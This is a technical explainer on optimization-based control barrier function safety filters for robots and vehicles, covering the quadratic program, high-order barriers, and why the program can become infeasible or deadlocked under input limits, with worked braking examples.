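# Infeasibility, deadlock and stalling in optimization-based safety filters

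## How a barrier-function safety filter works

A safety filter is a layer of software between a controller and the machine it drives. The controller, often a neural network trained by trial and error, proposes a nominal action, such as a speed, a steering angle or a motor torque. The filter checks this action against a mathematical description of what the machine must never do. If the two conflict, the filter substitutes the nearest action that complies. Engineers have used such filters on cars, quadrotors, walking robots and teams of small wheeled robots.

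Learned controllers need safety filters because training favours behaviour that scores well, and penalizing collisions makes them rarer but does not rule them out (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026, *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*). The controllers also behave worse on road layouts that the training did not include. A filter can work with any controller, good or bad, because its guarantee comes from a model of the machine and a function that measures the remaining safety margin.

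### The safe set and the barrier condition

The model has the form

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u, \qquad u \in U.$$

Here $x$ is the state (positions, speeds, headings), $u$ is the input, and $U$ is the set of inputs that the motors and brakes can deliver. $f$ describes how the state changes when the input is zero, and $g$ describes how the input affects that change. Control theorists call such a system control-affine because $u$ enters linearly, even though $f$ and $g$ may be nonlinear in $x$.

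The designer then chooses a function $h$ that is nonnegative at acceptable states, such as the distance to an obstacle minus a required clearance. The safe set is $C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$. Safety means that $C$ is forward invariant, so every trajectory that starts in $C$ stays in $C$. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) traces the mathematics to Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system without inputs has this property exactly when $h$ is not decreasing at any point of the boundary, provided the gradient of $h$ does not vanish there.

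Nagumo's condition concerns the boundary alone, and a controller built on it may have to switch abruptly on arrival. Some later methods went to the other extreme and required that $h$ never decrease anywhere, which forbids a robot ever to come closer to an obstacle than it already is. The control barrier function (CBF) sits between these. A function $h$ is a CBF if at every state

$$\sup_{u \in U}\big[L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u\big] \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

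Here $L_f h$ and $L_g h$ are the gradient of $h$ multiplied by $f$ and by $g$, so the bracket is $\dot h$, the rate at which the margin changes. The function $\alpha$ is strictly increasing with $\alpha(0) = 0$; the simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = kh$ with a positive constant $k$. The condition requires that some available input keep the margin from shrinking faster than $\alpha(h)$, a limit that falls to zero at the boundary.

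Any Lipschitz continuous controller (one whose output never changes infinitely fast with the state) that always picks such an input makes $C$ forward invariant, again provided that the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary. Outside $C$, the right-hand side is positive, so $h$ must increase, and a robot pushed out of the safe set by noise moves back toward it. Conversely, if the safe set is compact and some controller can keep the system inside it, then $h$ satisfies the condition on that set for some $\alpha$.

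A function with the right safe set is only a candidate CBF until it is proven that some available input satisfies the barrier condition at every safe state. Xu and colleagues note that no general method produces a proven CBF when inputs are limited, and that practitioners often use candidates instead. Some candidates are neural networks, as in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026).

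### The quadratic program

Once the robot has measured its state, $f$, $g$ and $h$ are just numbers, and the barrier condition becomes a linear inequality in $u$. The filter can therefore find its action by solving a quadratic program, the CBF-QP:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad L_f h_i(x) + L_g h_i(x)\,u \ge -\alpha_i(h_i(x)) \ \text{ for each } i, \qquad A_0 u \le b_0.$$

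The objective measures how far the executed action departs from the nominal action $u_{\text{nom}}$. Each barrier inequality covers one hazard, such as a wall, a lane edge or a neighbouring robot. The last line sets the input limits, such as a maximum braking force. The robot applies $u^*$ for one short interval, then measures its state again and solves a new program.

One case is easy to work by hand. A robot rolls along a straight track towards a wall, and its input $u$ is its speed towards the wall in metres per second. It must stay half a metre clear, so $h = d - 0.5$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall. Moving at speed $u$ shrinks the distance at rate $u$, hence $\dot h = -u$. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$ the barrier condition reads $-u \ge -0.5h$, or

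$$u \le 0.5\,h.$$

Suppose the policy commands 1 m/s throughout. Three metres from the wall, the cap is 1.25 m/s and the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 2.5 metres the cap equals the command, and closer to the wall the filter reduces the speed to the cap, which is 0.5 m/s at 1.5 metres and 0.1 m/s at 0.7 metres. Once the filter starts reducing the speed, the margin decays exponentially. Six seconds later the robot is about ten centimetres short of its limit and, in theory, still moving towards it. With a larger constant in $\alpha$, the robot would approach faster and slow down later. Standing still satisfies the inequality at every safe distance, so this particular program always has a solution.

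The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test of whether a point solves such a program, lend themselves to a mechanical reading. Leaving the input limits aside, they state that

$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, L_g h_i(x)^\top, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i\big[L_f h_i + L_g h_i u^* + \alpha_i(h_i)\big] = 0,$$

together with the barrier inequalities themselves. Each multiplier $\lambda_i$ is the strength with which one constraint pushes on the action, and the direction of the push is the one in which the input raises $h_i$ fastest. A constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero and exerts no push. A binding constraint pushes just hard enough to keep its inequality true. In the wall example, at 1.5 metres, the policy requests 1 m/s forward, the wall pushes back with $\lambda = 0.5$, and the robot moves at the difference. At the limit itself the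 push equals the request and the robot stops. With several hazards the pushes add up, and binding input limits contribute pushes of their own.

### Robots controlled by acceleration

Real vehicles cannot set their speed directly. Their motors and brakes produce acceleration, which changes distance only through speed. Let $v$ be the robot's speed towards the wall and let $u$ now be its acceleration in that direction. Then $\dot h = -v$, which does not contain $u$, so $L_g h = 0$. The barrier condition reduces to $v \le \alpha(h)$, which depends only on the current state, so the filter's choice of $u$ cannot affect whether it holds. The same problem arises in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) for a car that must keep its distance from a leader moving at constant speed, because the follower's acceleration is multiplied by zero in the condition.

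Their remedy is the high-order CBF. It depends on the relative degree of $h$, the number of times one must differentiate $h$ before the input shows up. For distance and acceleration that number is two, and the construction is

$$\psi_0 = h, \qquad \psi_1 = \dot\psi_0 + \alpha_1(\psi_0), \qquad \psi_2 = \dot\psi_1 + \alpha_2(\psi_1),$$

with the requirement $\psi_2 \ge 0$. For a relative degree $m$ the chain continues to $\psi_m$. If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are multiplications by constants $k_1$ and $k_2$, the requirement written out in full is

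$$L_f^2 h(x) + L_g L_f h(x)\,u + (k_1 + k_2)\,L_f h(x) + k_1 k_2\, h(x) \ge 0.$$

This condition is also linear in $u$, so it replaces the ordinary barrier inequality in the quadratic program. Keeping $\psi_2$ nonnegative prevents $\psi_1$ from becoming negative, which in turn prevents $h$ from becoming negative. For the robot and the wall, with both constants equal to one, the filter enforces $u \le h - 2v$. At 1 m/s, the robot can no longer speed up when the margin is 2 m, and it must brake at at least 1 m/s² when the margin is 1 m.

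The guarantee requires both $h$ and $\psi_1$ to be nonnegative at the start. The filter therefore protects only some of the states in which the robot is clear of the wall. The protected set must be smaller because a robot can be some distance from an obstacle and already moving too fast to avoid it. Xiao and Belta give the extreme case of a system exactly on the boundary and moving outward, for which $\psi_1$ is negative under every choice of $\alpha_1$.

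There is another way round the problem, which is to put speed into $h$ from the start. For two robots $i$ and $j$ that can brake at $a_i$ and $a_j$, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, use

$$h_{ij} = \sqrt{2(a_i + a_j)\big(\|\Delta p\| - D_s\big)} + \frac{\Delta p^\top \Delta v}{\|\Delta p\|},$$

where $\Delta p$ and $\Delta v$ are the relative position and velocity and $D_s$ is the required separation. The square root is the highest closing speed from which full braking by both robots still preserves the separation, and the other term is the rate at which the gap is opening (negative when it closes). Acceleration appears in the first derivative of this function, and the ordinary barrier condition suffices.

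### From cruise control to learned policies

Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada introduced the CBF-QP in 2014 for adaptive cruise control, in which a car holds a set speed until a slower one appears ahead. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) presented the full theory in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, published in a journal in 2017. Their program relaxes the desired-speed requirement with a slack variable, which lets the program violate a constraint at a penalty, but allows no slack in the safe-distance requirement.

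Wang and colleagues extended the method to teams of robots. Their centralized program minimizes the total change to all the nominal commands, subject to one barrier inequality for each pair of robots, or 28 inequalities for eight robots. They then split each inequality between the two robots, so that each robot can solve its own small program that considers only its neighbours. In one experiment, eight wheeled robots swapped places across a confined workspace while running controllers that ignored collisions. The filters altered the commands near the crowded centre, and all eight robots reached their destinations. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a remotely accessible testbed that applies the same kind of barrier certificate to its users' commands, modifying them only when a collision is imminent.

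A safety filter handles a learned policy like any other controller that may output unsafe actions. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019) is an early example of combining a learned policy with a barrier-function filter. Other safeguards for learned policies restrict the choice to verified actions or replace an unsafe action with a verified one. The CBF-QP instead moves the action to the closest one that meets its constraints, which tends to keep interventions small.

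In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that maps each state to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each action. After every step the environment returns a reward, a number the designer defines, such as a bonus for progress towards the goal or a penalty for a crash. Training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward one hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) gives these definitions alongside the control theory, though its notation table gives $h$ the opposite sign, with the safe set at $h \le 0$.

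### Safety without progress

Forward invariance guarantees that the robot will not leave the safe set, but it does not determine where the robot goes inside that set. A robot that stays parked in the middle of the set forever is safe. Computer science has long distinguished safety, which means that bad things do not happen, from liveness, which means that good things eventually do. The 2016 paper by Ames, Xu and their colleagues claims progress towards the goal only where the goal and the safety constraint do not conflict.

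Kushwaha and Biron list feasibility and deadlock among the open problems of filters that enforce hard barrier constraints on learned policies. A filtered robot can also fail because the policy itself fails. These three failures are easy to confuse because any of them may leave the robot motionless.

The program is infeasible when no input satisfies all the constraints at once. The solver then has no action to return, and the safety guarantee lapses. For example, when the accelerating robot is moving at 2 m/s with a margin of two metres, the high-order condition requires braking at 2 m/s². If the robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s², the program has no solution, even though the robot could stop in under a metre and a half.

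In a deadlock, the program has a solution, but that solution keeps the robot at rest. Wang and colleagues define a deadlock as a robot at rest whose nominal command is not zero. In the KKT conditions, the constraint terms exactly cancel that command. Their definition also includes robots at rest with no admissible input, which this report treats as infeasibility. A single robot can also come to rest this way, at a point called an undesired equilibrium. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) reports that these equilibria can be asymptotically stable.

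Stalling, by contrast, comes from the policy. The nominal action is itself to wait, either because waiting earned more reward in training or because the policy could not unlearn the habit during training, so the filter has nothing to correct.

A log of the nominal action, the executed action and the solver's status will usually distinguish the three cases. A missing solution indicates infeasibility, a nonzero nominal action with no resulting motion indicates deadlock, and a nominal action of standing still, short of the goal and with nothing to wait for, suggests stalling. The solver's status is needed because infeasibility can look like deadlock to an observer. Wang and colleagues' robots, for example, brake to a halt when their program has no solution and stay there until it has one again.

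## Why the quadratic program runs out of solutions

The action that the policy proposes does not affect whether the CBF-QP has a solution at a given moment. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that this nominal action enters only the objective, while feasibility depends only on the constraints. A better policy may keep the robot away from states where the program has no solution, but once the robot is in such a state, no proposed action can make the program feasible.

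The quadratic program most often has no solution because the motors and brakes are too weak to satisfy the barrier condition. In *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters*, Dorsey, Garg and Goel (2026) consider a program with unlimited inputs, one safety constraint and one constraint that drives the system to its goal. They show that it fails only if the input no longer appears in one of the constraints, or if both constraints restrict the input along the same line and contradict each other. Sampling can also leave the program without a solution, because an input that satisfies every constraint now can lead to a state where no input does.

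### Input limits

Consider a car approaching a stopped obstacle. Its speed is $v$, its free distance $h$ is the gap minus the required clearance, and its acceleration $u$ can take any value between −6 and 3 m/s². Since $\dot h = -v$ and $\dot v = u$, the high-order construction with both gains equal to $\alpha$ gives $\psi_1 = \alpha h - v$ and $\psi_2 = -u - 2\alpha v + \alpha^2 h$. The filter therefore enforces

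$$u \le \alpha^2 h - 2\alpha v,$$

and the program is infeasible exactly when the right-hand side is below −6.

Suppose the policy holds a constant speed $v_0$, so that the nominal acceleration is zero. The filter does nothing while the cap is positive. It first acts where $\alpha^2 h = 2\alpha v_0$, at

$$h = \frac{2v_0}{\alpha}.$$

From there on the acceleration equals the cap. Substituting $v = -\dot h$ and $u = -\ddot h$ gives

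$$\ddot h + 2\alpha \dot h + \alpha^2 h = 0,$$

which is the equation of a critically damped spring. With $h(0) = 2v_0/\alpha$ and $\dot h(0) = -v_0$, its solution and the resulting speed and braking are

$$h(t) = v_0\Big(\frac{2}{\alpha} + t\Big)e^{-\alpha t}, \qquad v(t) = v_0(1+\alpha t)e^{-\alpha t}, \qquad -u(t) = \alpha^2 v_0\, t\, e^{-\alpha t}.$$

The braking starts at zero, grows, and fades again as the car creeps up to its limit. Its derivative vanishes at $t = 1/\alpha$, where the braking reaches its peak of

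$$\frac{\alpha v_0}{e}, \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

At 15 m/s with $\alpha = 1$, the filter starts braking 30 metres out and the demand peaks at 5.5 m/s² one second later. The brakes can deliver that, so the program stays feasible throughout. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter first acts at 15 metres and the demand would peak at 11 m/s². The program becomes infeasible about 0.13 seconds after the filter starts to act. The car was already unable to stop within the clearance when the filter first acted, because stopping from 15 m/s at 6 m/s² takes $15^2/12 = 18.75$ metres. Even with full braking from the moment of infeasibility, it would reach the edge of the clearance at about 7.5 m/s.

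A gain that works at one speed can fail at a higher one. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound $\alpha v_0/e \le 6$ holds up to 16.3 m/s. At 20 m/s the filter would start to brake at 40 metres, more than the 33.3 metres that full braking needs, but the program would still become infeasible half a second later. The early braking is too gentle, so the condition then requires up to 7.4 m/s².

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, describes the trade-off in general terms. A steep $\alpha$ lets the robot brake late, which may require more than the actuators can deliver. A shallow $\alpha$ requires less effort but keeps the robot away from obstacles it could safely pass.

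A low gain can also make the program infeasible when the car could still stop in time. Suppose the car with $\alpha = 1$ rounds a corner at 15 m/s and first detects the obstacle at 20 metres. The cap is $20 - 30 = -10$ m/s², which the brakes cannot reach, so the program has no solution. Full braking would still stop the car 1.25 metres short of the obstacle.

The table shows what the condition requires at 15 m/s, with a nominal acceleration of zero, for an obstacle that appears at various distances.

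| Free distance | Can full braking stop the car? | Program with α = 1 | Program with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 30 m | yes | no correction | no correction |
| 24 to 30 m | yes | brakes | no correction |
| 18.75 to 24 m | yes | no solution | no correction |
| 15 to 18.75 m | no | no solution | no correction |
| 13.5 to 15 m | no | no solution | brakes |
| below 13.5 m | no | no solution | no solution |

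With $\alpha = 1$, the filter has no solution between 18.75 and 24 metres, even though the car could still stop. With $\alpha = 2$, it has a solution between 13.5 and 18.75 metres, where the car can no longer stop. Whether the solver finds a solution therefore does not establish whether the car is safe.

### Candidate and valid barrier functions

Both errors arise because $h$, with these gains and these brakes, is only a candidate CBF. For it to be valid, some admissible input must satisfy the CBF condition at each state in the claimed safe set. For a high-order CBF, that set contains only the states where both $h$ and $\psi_1$ are nonnegative. With $\alpha = 1$, the car at 20 metres and 15 m/s is in this set, but the quadratic program still has no solution.

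Kim uses an extreme example to show why one must prove that a safe controller exists. A point mass against a wall moves towards it at the speed of light, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². If one assumes that a safe controller exists, one can "prove" this system safe. The true safe set must link distance to speed, because the mass needs a distance of at least $v^2/(2u_{\max})$ to stop, which for the car is $v^2/12$. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) likewise distinguishes, for vehicles with limited inputs, between a constraint set and a set that the vehicle can stay inside.

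Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, give a two-stage test for distinguishing intrinsic from representational infeasibility. The test starts at the boundary of the safe set. If at some boundary point every admissible input lets the state escape, the infeasibility is intrinsic. No other choice of $h$ or $\alpha$ can then make the set safe, so the designer must shrink the set or change the machine. If the boundary passes the check but the program still fails somewhere inside the set, the infeasibility is representational and comes from the choice of $h$ or $\alpha$.

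These labels apply to whole sets of states, which matters when inferring a label from a single failure. The set of all states with $h \ge 0$ is intrinsically infeasible for the car because it includes states where the car is at full speed with no room left to stop. The car at 20 metres is in that set but can still stop.

Shrinking the set to the states from which the car can stop removes the problem. The square-root function that Wang and colleagues used for pairs of robots becomes, for one braking car,

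$$b = \sqrt{12h} - v, \qquad \dot b = -\frac{6v}{\sqrt{12h}} - u.$$

Wherever $b \ge 0$ and $h > 0$, the fraction is at most 6, so full braking makes $\dot b$ nonnegative and satisfies the barrier condition for any gain. At 20 metres and 15 m/s, with a gain of 1, the new condition requires braking at 5.3 m/s², compared with 10 m/s² under the old one. This simple car has a formula for its stopping distance, but a valid function is harder to find for a more complex machine. Methods that guarantee feasibility in advance are largely ways of finding one.

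Lin and colleagues also give an example of purely representational infeasibility in which the gain has the opposite effect. Their system is $\dot x = \nu x(1-x^2) + xu$ with $|u| \le \nu/4$ and the safe set $-1 \le x \le 1$, described by $h = 1 - x^2$. At the edges the drift vanishes, and the input can easily keep the state inside. Further in, the drift pushes outward more strongly than the input can resist. With $\alpha(h) = \nu h/2$, the condition has a solution everywhere. With the smaller gain $\nu h/4$, solving the inequality shows that no input satisfies the condition for $|x|$ between about 0.42 and 0.83, because the drift carries the state toward the edge faster than the condition allows. Lowering the gain therefore does not reliably restore feasibility.

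### Constraints that contradict each other

A robot whose control input is its speed avoids most of this trouble, because standing still satisfies the conditions for any number of stationary obstacles at once. Kim calls such systems passively safe and objects that papers often state a theorem for general control-affine systems and then test it on robots modelled this way. Those experiments provide little evidence about feasibility for machines with inertia.

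Moving obstacles take away the easy solution. In the earlier example of the robot on the straight track, with $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the barrier condition for the wall is $u \le 0.3$ m/s if the robot is 0.6 metres from its limit there. Suppose a cart also approaches from behind at 1 m/s and is 0.6 metres from its own limit. That margin changes at the rate $u - 1$, so the condition for the cart is $u \ge 0.7$ m/s. The robot can satisfy either condition alone, but not both.

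A form of Farkas' lemma, a standard result on systems of linear inequalities, gives the general test. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, use it for a filter that must respect a state constraint and an input constraint at once. An input $u$ with

$$b_1^\top u \ge a_1 \quad\text{and}\quad b_2^\top u \ge a_2$$

exists if and only if

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 = 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; \lambda_1 a_1 + \lambda_2 a_2 \le 0 \qquad \text{for all } \lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0.$$

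Suppose we multiply the inequalities by nonnegative weights and add them. If the input cancels, the left side of the sum is zero, so a positive right side means that no input satisfies all the inequalities. By the lemma, the converse also holds, so if no weights produce such a contradiction, some input satisfies them all. For the robot between wall and cart, $b_1 = -1$, $a_1 = -0.3$, $b_2 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0.7$. Equal weights cancel the input and leave $0 \ge 0.4$.

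For two constraints, the test reduces to three checks. If $b_1$ is zero, $a_1$ must not be positive, and likewise for $b_2$ and $a_2$. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ point in exactly opposite directions, $a_1\|b_2\| + a_2\|b_1\|$ must not be positive. In every other case a solution exists, provided the inputs are unlimited. For example, if two walls meet at an angle, a robot with unlimited acceleration always has some input, possibly a large one, that satisfies both constraints.

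Input limits are inequalities too, and they can complete a contradiction that two barriers alone do not produce. Breeden and Panagou (2022), in *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints*, send a robot in the plane towards the tip of a wedge formed by two walls. Each component of its acceleration lies between −1 and 1. Take walls at 45 degrees to the direction of travel and let the robot move at 1 m/s, a quarter of a metre from the tip. If $u_1$ is the forward and $u_2$ the sideways acceleration, the two barrier conditions become

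$$u_1 + u_2 \le -2, \qquad u_1 - u_2 \le -2.$$

Full braking satisfies the condition for either wall when combined with a full swerve, to one side for the first wall and to the other side for the second. Adding the two conditions gives $u_1 \le -2$, which requires twice the braking available. Each barrier function is therefore a valid CBF by itself, but the pair is infeasible. In this case a collision is in fact unavoidable, because the robot needs half a metre to stop.

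Requirements other than safety can cause the same conflict. Dorsey and colleagues impose convergence to the goal as a hard constraint alongside the barrier condition, and do not guarantee that their program is feasible. Allowing slack in the goal constraint removes this source of infeasibility, but the robot may then fail to reach the goal.

### Exact conditions for linear systems

For most robots the vectors and offsets in Farkas' test change with the state, and the filter can only run the test at the state it is in. Mousavi and colleagues study a case where a designer can settle the question before the robot moves. The system is linear, $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, each safety function is affine, $h_i = a_i^\top x - b_i$, and the gains are constants. Every barrier condition, high-order or not, then takes the form

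$$\ell_i^\top u + \beta_i(x) \ge 0,$$

where the vector $\ell_i$ is constant and $\beta_i$ is affine in $x$. If the input limits are linear too, Farkas' lemma shows that the states with a solution form a polyhedron.

Listing the faces of that polyhedron can be laborious in general. It becomes simple when constraints share directions. Mousavi and colleagues group all constraints whose vectors $\ell_i$ are parallel, including those that point in opposite directions. Each group limits a single number, the component of the input along the shared direction, so it amounts to a set of lower and upper bounds on that number. If the groups' directions are linearly independent and the actuators can set each component independently within its own range, the program is feasible if and only if, in every group,

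$$\max(\text{lower bounds}) \le \min(\text{upper bounds}),$$

with the actuator limits counted among the bounds. With a single scalar input, as in the car, one such comparison settles everything.

Their double-integrator example, a point mass controlled by acceleration, has five safety constraints and an input between −2 and 2. The state with position 2 and velocity −2.8 is in the protected set under all five high-order conditions, but one constraint requires $u \ge 2.6$, which exceeds the input limit. For the two constraints on position alone, the redesign halves the lower gains, the ones that enter $\psi_1$, which removes that state from the protected set. Using the same final gain of at least 7/19 (about 0.37) for all five constraints then makes the program feasible at every remaining state.

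Different gains play different roles here, and this resolves an apparent contradiction with Kim's advice. Mousavi and colleagues prove that, with the lower gains fixed, raising a final gain can only relax the constraints on the protected set. The braking car shows why that helps at some states and not at others. With separate gains $k_1$ and $k_2$, its condition reads

$$u \le -k_1 v + k_2\,(k_1 h - v).$$

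At 20 metres and 15 m/s with $k_1 = 1$, the bracket equals 5, and raising $k_2$ from 1 to 1.8 restores feasibility. On the edge of the protected set, where $k_1 h = v$, the bracket is zero, so the final gain $k_2$ has no effect and the condition requires braking at $k_1 v$. Mousavi and colleagues base their criterion for a bounded polyhedral protected set on this observation. A sufficiently large common final gain exists if and only if the rest of the inequality holds at every corner where the gain's coefficient is zero.

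The car passes the feasibility test at speeds up to 15 m/s if $15k_1 \le 6$, so $k_1$ can be at most 0.4, and then any positive $k_2$ works. Keeping the program feasible this way requires extra distance. With $k_1 = 0.4$, the protected set requires 37.5 metres of free road at 15 m/s, exactly twice what full braking needs.

Mousavi and colleagues also tested their filter on a nonlinear simulation of a fixed-wing aircraft, where six constraints on roll rate, sideslip and lateral load form two groups. All three quantities stayed within their limits during a 30-second manoeuvre. This result supports the design but does not certify it, because the feasibility proofs cover only the linear model in continuous time.

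### A vanishing input coefficient

The high-order construction deals with barriers whose input coefficient $L_g h$ is zero at every state. The coefficient can also be zero only at particular states, even if the ordinary condition works elsewhere in the system. At those states, the input cannot affect whether the condition holds, even with unlimited actuators.

Mousavi and colleagues analyse a single quadratic barrier that keeps the state outside an ellipsoid,

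$$h(x) = (x - x_c)^\top P\,(x - x_c) - \rho,$$

with $P$ positive definite, $\rho > 0$ and no limits on the input. The input coefficient is $2B^\top P(x - x_c)$, which is zero on a line or plane through the centre. If some constant input can hold the system at the centre $x_c$, the program is feasible at every safe state if and only if

$$N^\top (PA + A^\top P)\,N \succeq 0,$$

where the columns of $N$ span the directions in which the coefficient vanishes, and the symbol means that the matrix has no negative eigenvalue. For other centres they derive a similar matrix inequality. The barrier gain appears in neither. If the condition fails for one positive gain it fails for all of them, and raising the gain cannot restore feasibility.

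A small calculation makes this less mysterious. Take a point mass with position $x_1$ and velocity $x_2$, and the barrier $h = x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2 - 1$. Then

$$\dot h = (2x_1 + x_2)\,x_2 + (x_1 + 2x_2)\,u,$$

and the input drops out wherever $x_1 = -2x_2$. One such point is $x_1 = 1.155$, $x_2 = -0.577$. It lies on the boundary, so $h = 0$ and the gain multiplies zero, while $\dot h = -1$ for every input. The state must enter the forbidden ellipse. Further out on the same line $h$ is positive and a large gain does help. With a gain of 2 the program is infeasible from the boundary out to $x_1 = 1.63$, and with a gain of 11 only out to 1.21. The bad stretch shrinks as the gain rises but never disappears.

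Changing the sign of the middle term gives the barrier that Mousavi and colleagues simulated. With this barrier, the mass drifts away from the ellipse wherever the input drops out of the constraint, so the quadratic program is feasible for every positive gain. They proved this for one quadratic constraint. Several such barriers may each pass the test and still be incompatible.

### Conditions that look one step ahead

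The quadratic program can have a solution now and none later. Suppose the car with $\alpha = 1$ first detects the obstacle at 24.5 metres. The condition requires braking at 5.5 m/s², which is available, so the filter returns exactly that. As the car gets closer, the required braking increases and exceeds the available 6 m/s² in under 0.2 seconds. Full braking from the start would have stopped the car almost six metres short of its limit. The program does not return this action because it minimizes the change to the nominal action at the current state and contains no information about the next state.

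A digital controller updates its input at intervals. Xu and colleagues examine the discrete-time version of the barrier condition, which lets the margin shrink by at most a fixed fraction per sampling step. That fraction does not depend on speed, whereas stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Suppose the same car is travelling at 15 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds and a permitted shrinkage of 10% per step. Its current speed already determines its position at the next instant, so braking now first affects its position one step after that.

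If the margin at the next instant will be 14.8 metres, the car may cover 1.48 metres in the following step, so it must slow to 14.8 m/s. This requires mild braking at 2 m/s². One step later, the margin is 13.3 metres and the permitted speed is 13.3 m/s. Slowing to that speed in one step would require braking at nearly 15 m/s², so the program is infeasible. The condition had let the car keep its full speed while the margin was large, even past the last point from which it could stop.

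*Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, 2020) describes the same failure in adaptive cruise control. The program computes a driving force and holds it constant until the next sampling instant. By then the car may have reached a state where the high-order condition requires more braking than the limit allows. An earlier design added a minimum braking distance as a constraint to keep the car away from such states, but Xiao and colleagues note that this constraint can itself conflict with the braking limit.

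## The case for guaranteeing feasibility in advance

A filter's optimization program tends to have no solution when the robot is moving fast, close to an obstacle or hemmed in, which is also when the filter matters most. Some engineers therefore conclude that the designer must prove, before the robot moves, that the filter is recursively feasible, meaning that a solution at the current step guarantees a solution at every later step.

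Xu and colleagues criticize earlier filters for connected vehicles, which exchange data by radio. The safety proofs for those filters assume that the quadratic program is feasible at every step, which is the hard part to prove. The alternative is to protect a smaller set of states that the robot never leaves and where a solution always exists. Designers have found such sets by adding a constraint, designing several barriers together, and predicting a backup manoeuvre.

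### Adding a constraint that keeps the program feasible

Xiao and colleagues start from the conflict between the barrier condition and the brakes. For the braking car with both gains equal to $\alpha$, the high-order condition requires the car to brake at

$$D = 2\alpha v - \alpha^2 h$$

or harder, so the program has a solution as long as $D \le 6$. They treat this inequality as another safety requirement and impose a barrier condition on it as well.

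The new condition could conflict with the brakes in its turn, which would call for a further constraint, and so on without end. To avoid this, Xiao and colleagues choose the gain of the new condition so that it equals the old condition plus a remainder $\varphi$. Any input that satisfies the old condition then also satisfies the new one, provided that $\varphi \ge 0$. For the car, $\varphi = 6 - \alpha v/2$, so the extra constraint is simply a speed limit:

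$$v \le \frac{12}{\alpha}.$$

It is easy to check that this works. The filter enforces $u \le -D$, and therefore

$$\dot D = 2\alpha u + \alpha^2 v \le -2\alpha D + \alpha^2 v.$$

When $D$ reaches 6, the right-hand side is $\alpha(\alpha v - 12)$, which is not positive below the speed limit. Therefore, if the brakes can deliver the required braking at the start, they always can. The speed limit cannot conflict with the barrier condition, because both are upper bounds on the acceleration and full braking satisfies both.

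Guaranteeing feasibility in advance requires a lower speed limit. With $\alpha = 1$ the limit is 12 m/s, although the program would stay feasible up to 16.3 m/s for a car approaching the obstacle at constant speed. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.8 raises the limit to 15 m/s, but the filter then starts to brake at 37.5 metres instead of 30.

Xiao and colleagues found the same trade-off in their cruise-control simulation, where a car with a desired speed of 24 m/s follows a leader driving at 13.89 m/s. With gains of 1 and 2, the program became infeasible once the car exceeded the limit of about 19.8 m/s. Enforcing the limit kept the program feasible but prevented the car from reaching its desired speed. Gains of 0.5 and 1 raised the limit to about 25.7 m/s, and the car reached 24 m/s while the program remained feasible throughout.

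A more serious objection, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, is that a general system may have no suitable $\varphi$. The proof requires that the input affect $\varphi$ in the same direction as it affects the barrier condition, and that $\varphi$ not decrease when the input is zero. Xiao and colleagues also note that several hazards would need several feasibility constraints, which must not conflict.

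### Designing several barriers for the same actuators

Breeden and Panagou consider several hazards at once and assume that the designer can already construct a valid CBF for each hazard alone. They construct each CBF as if the actuators were weaker than they are, which reserves some control authority for satisfying all the conditions together.

In the earlier example of the robot heading for the tip of a wedge, the barriers for the two walls relied on full swerves in opposite directions. Suppose the designer instead constructs each barrier for inputs with $|u_1| + |u_2| \le 1$. At 1 m/s, the barriers now keep the robot at least half a metre from the tip, rather than a quarter. At that distance the two conditions are

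$$u_1 + u_2 \le -1, \qquad u_1 - u_2 \le -1,$$

and full braking without any swerve satisfies both. Half a metre is also exactly the distance the robot needs to stop, so in this case the reserve costs nothing that the robot could have used.

The general theorem requires that the barriers do not interfere, meaning that for any two of them, the input directions that raise the margins fastest are at most 90 degrees apart. The input that satisfies one condition, plus the part of the second input that is perpendicular to it, then satisfies both conditions. The designer chooses the reduced input set so that all such sums stay within the real limits. If the limit applies to the overall magnitude of the input, each barrier may use 71% of it with two input components and 58% with three. Under these conditions, any number of barriers has a joint solution at every state they protect.

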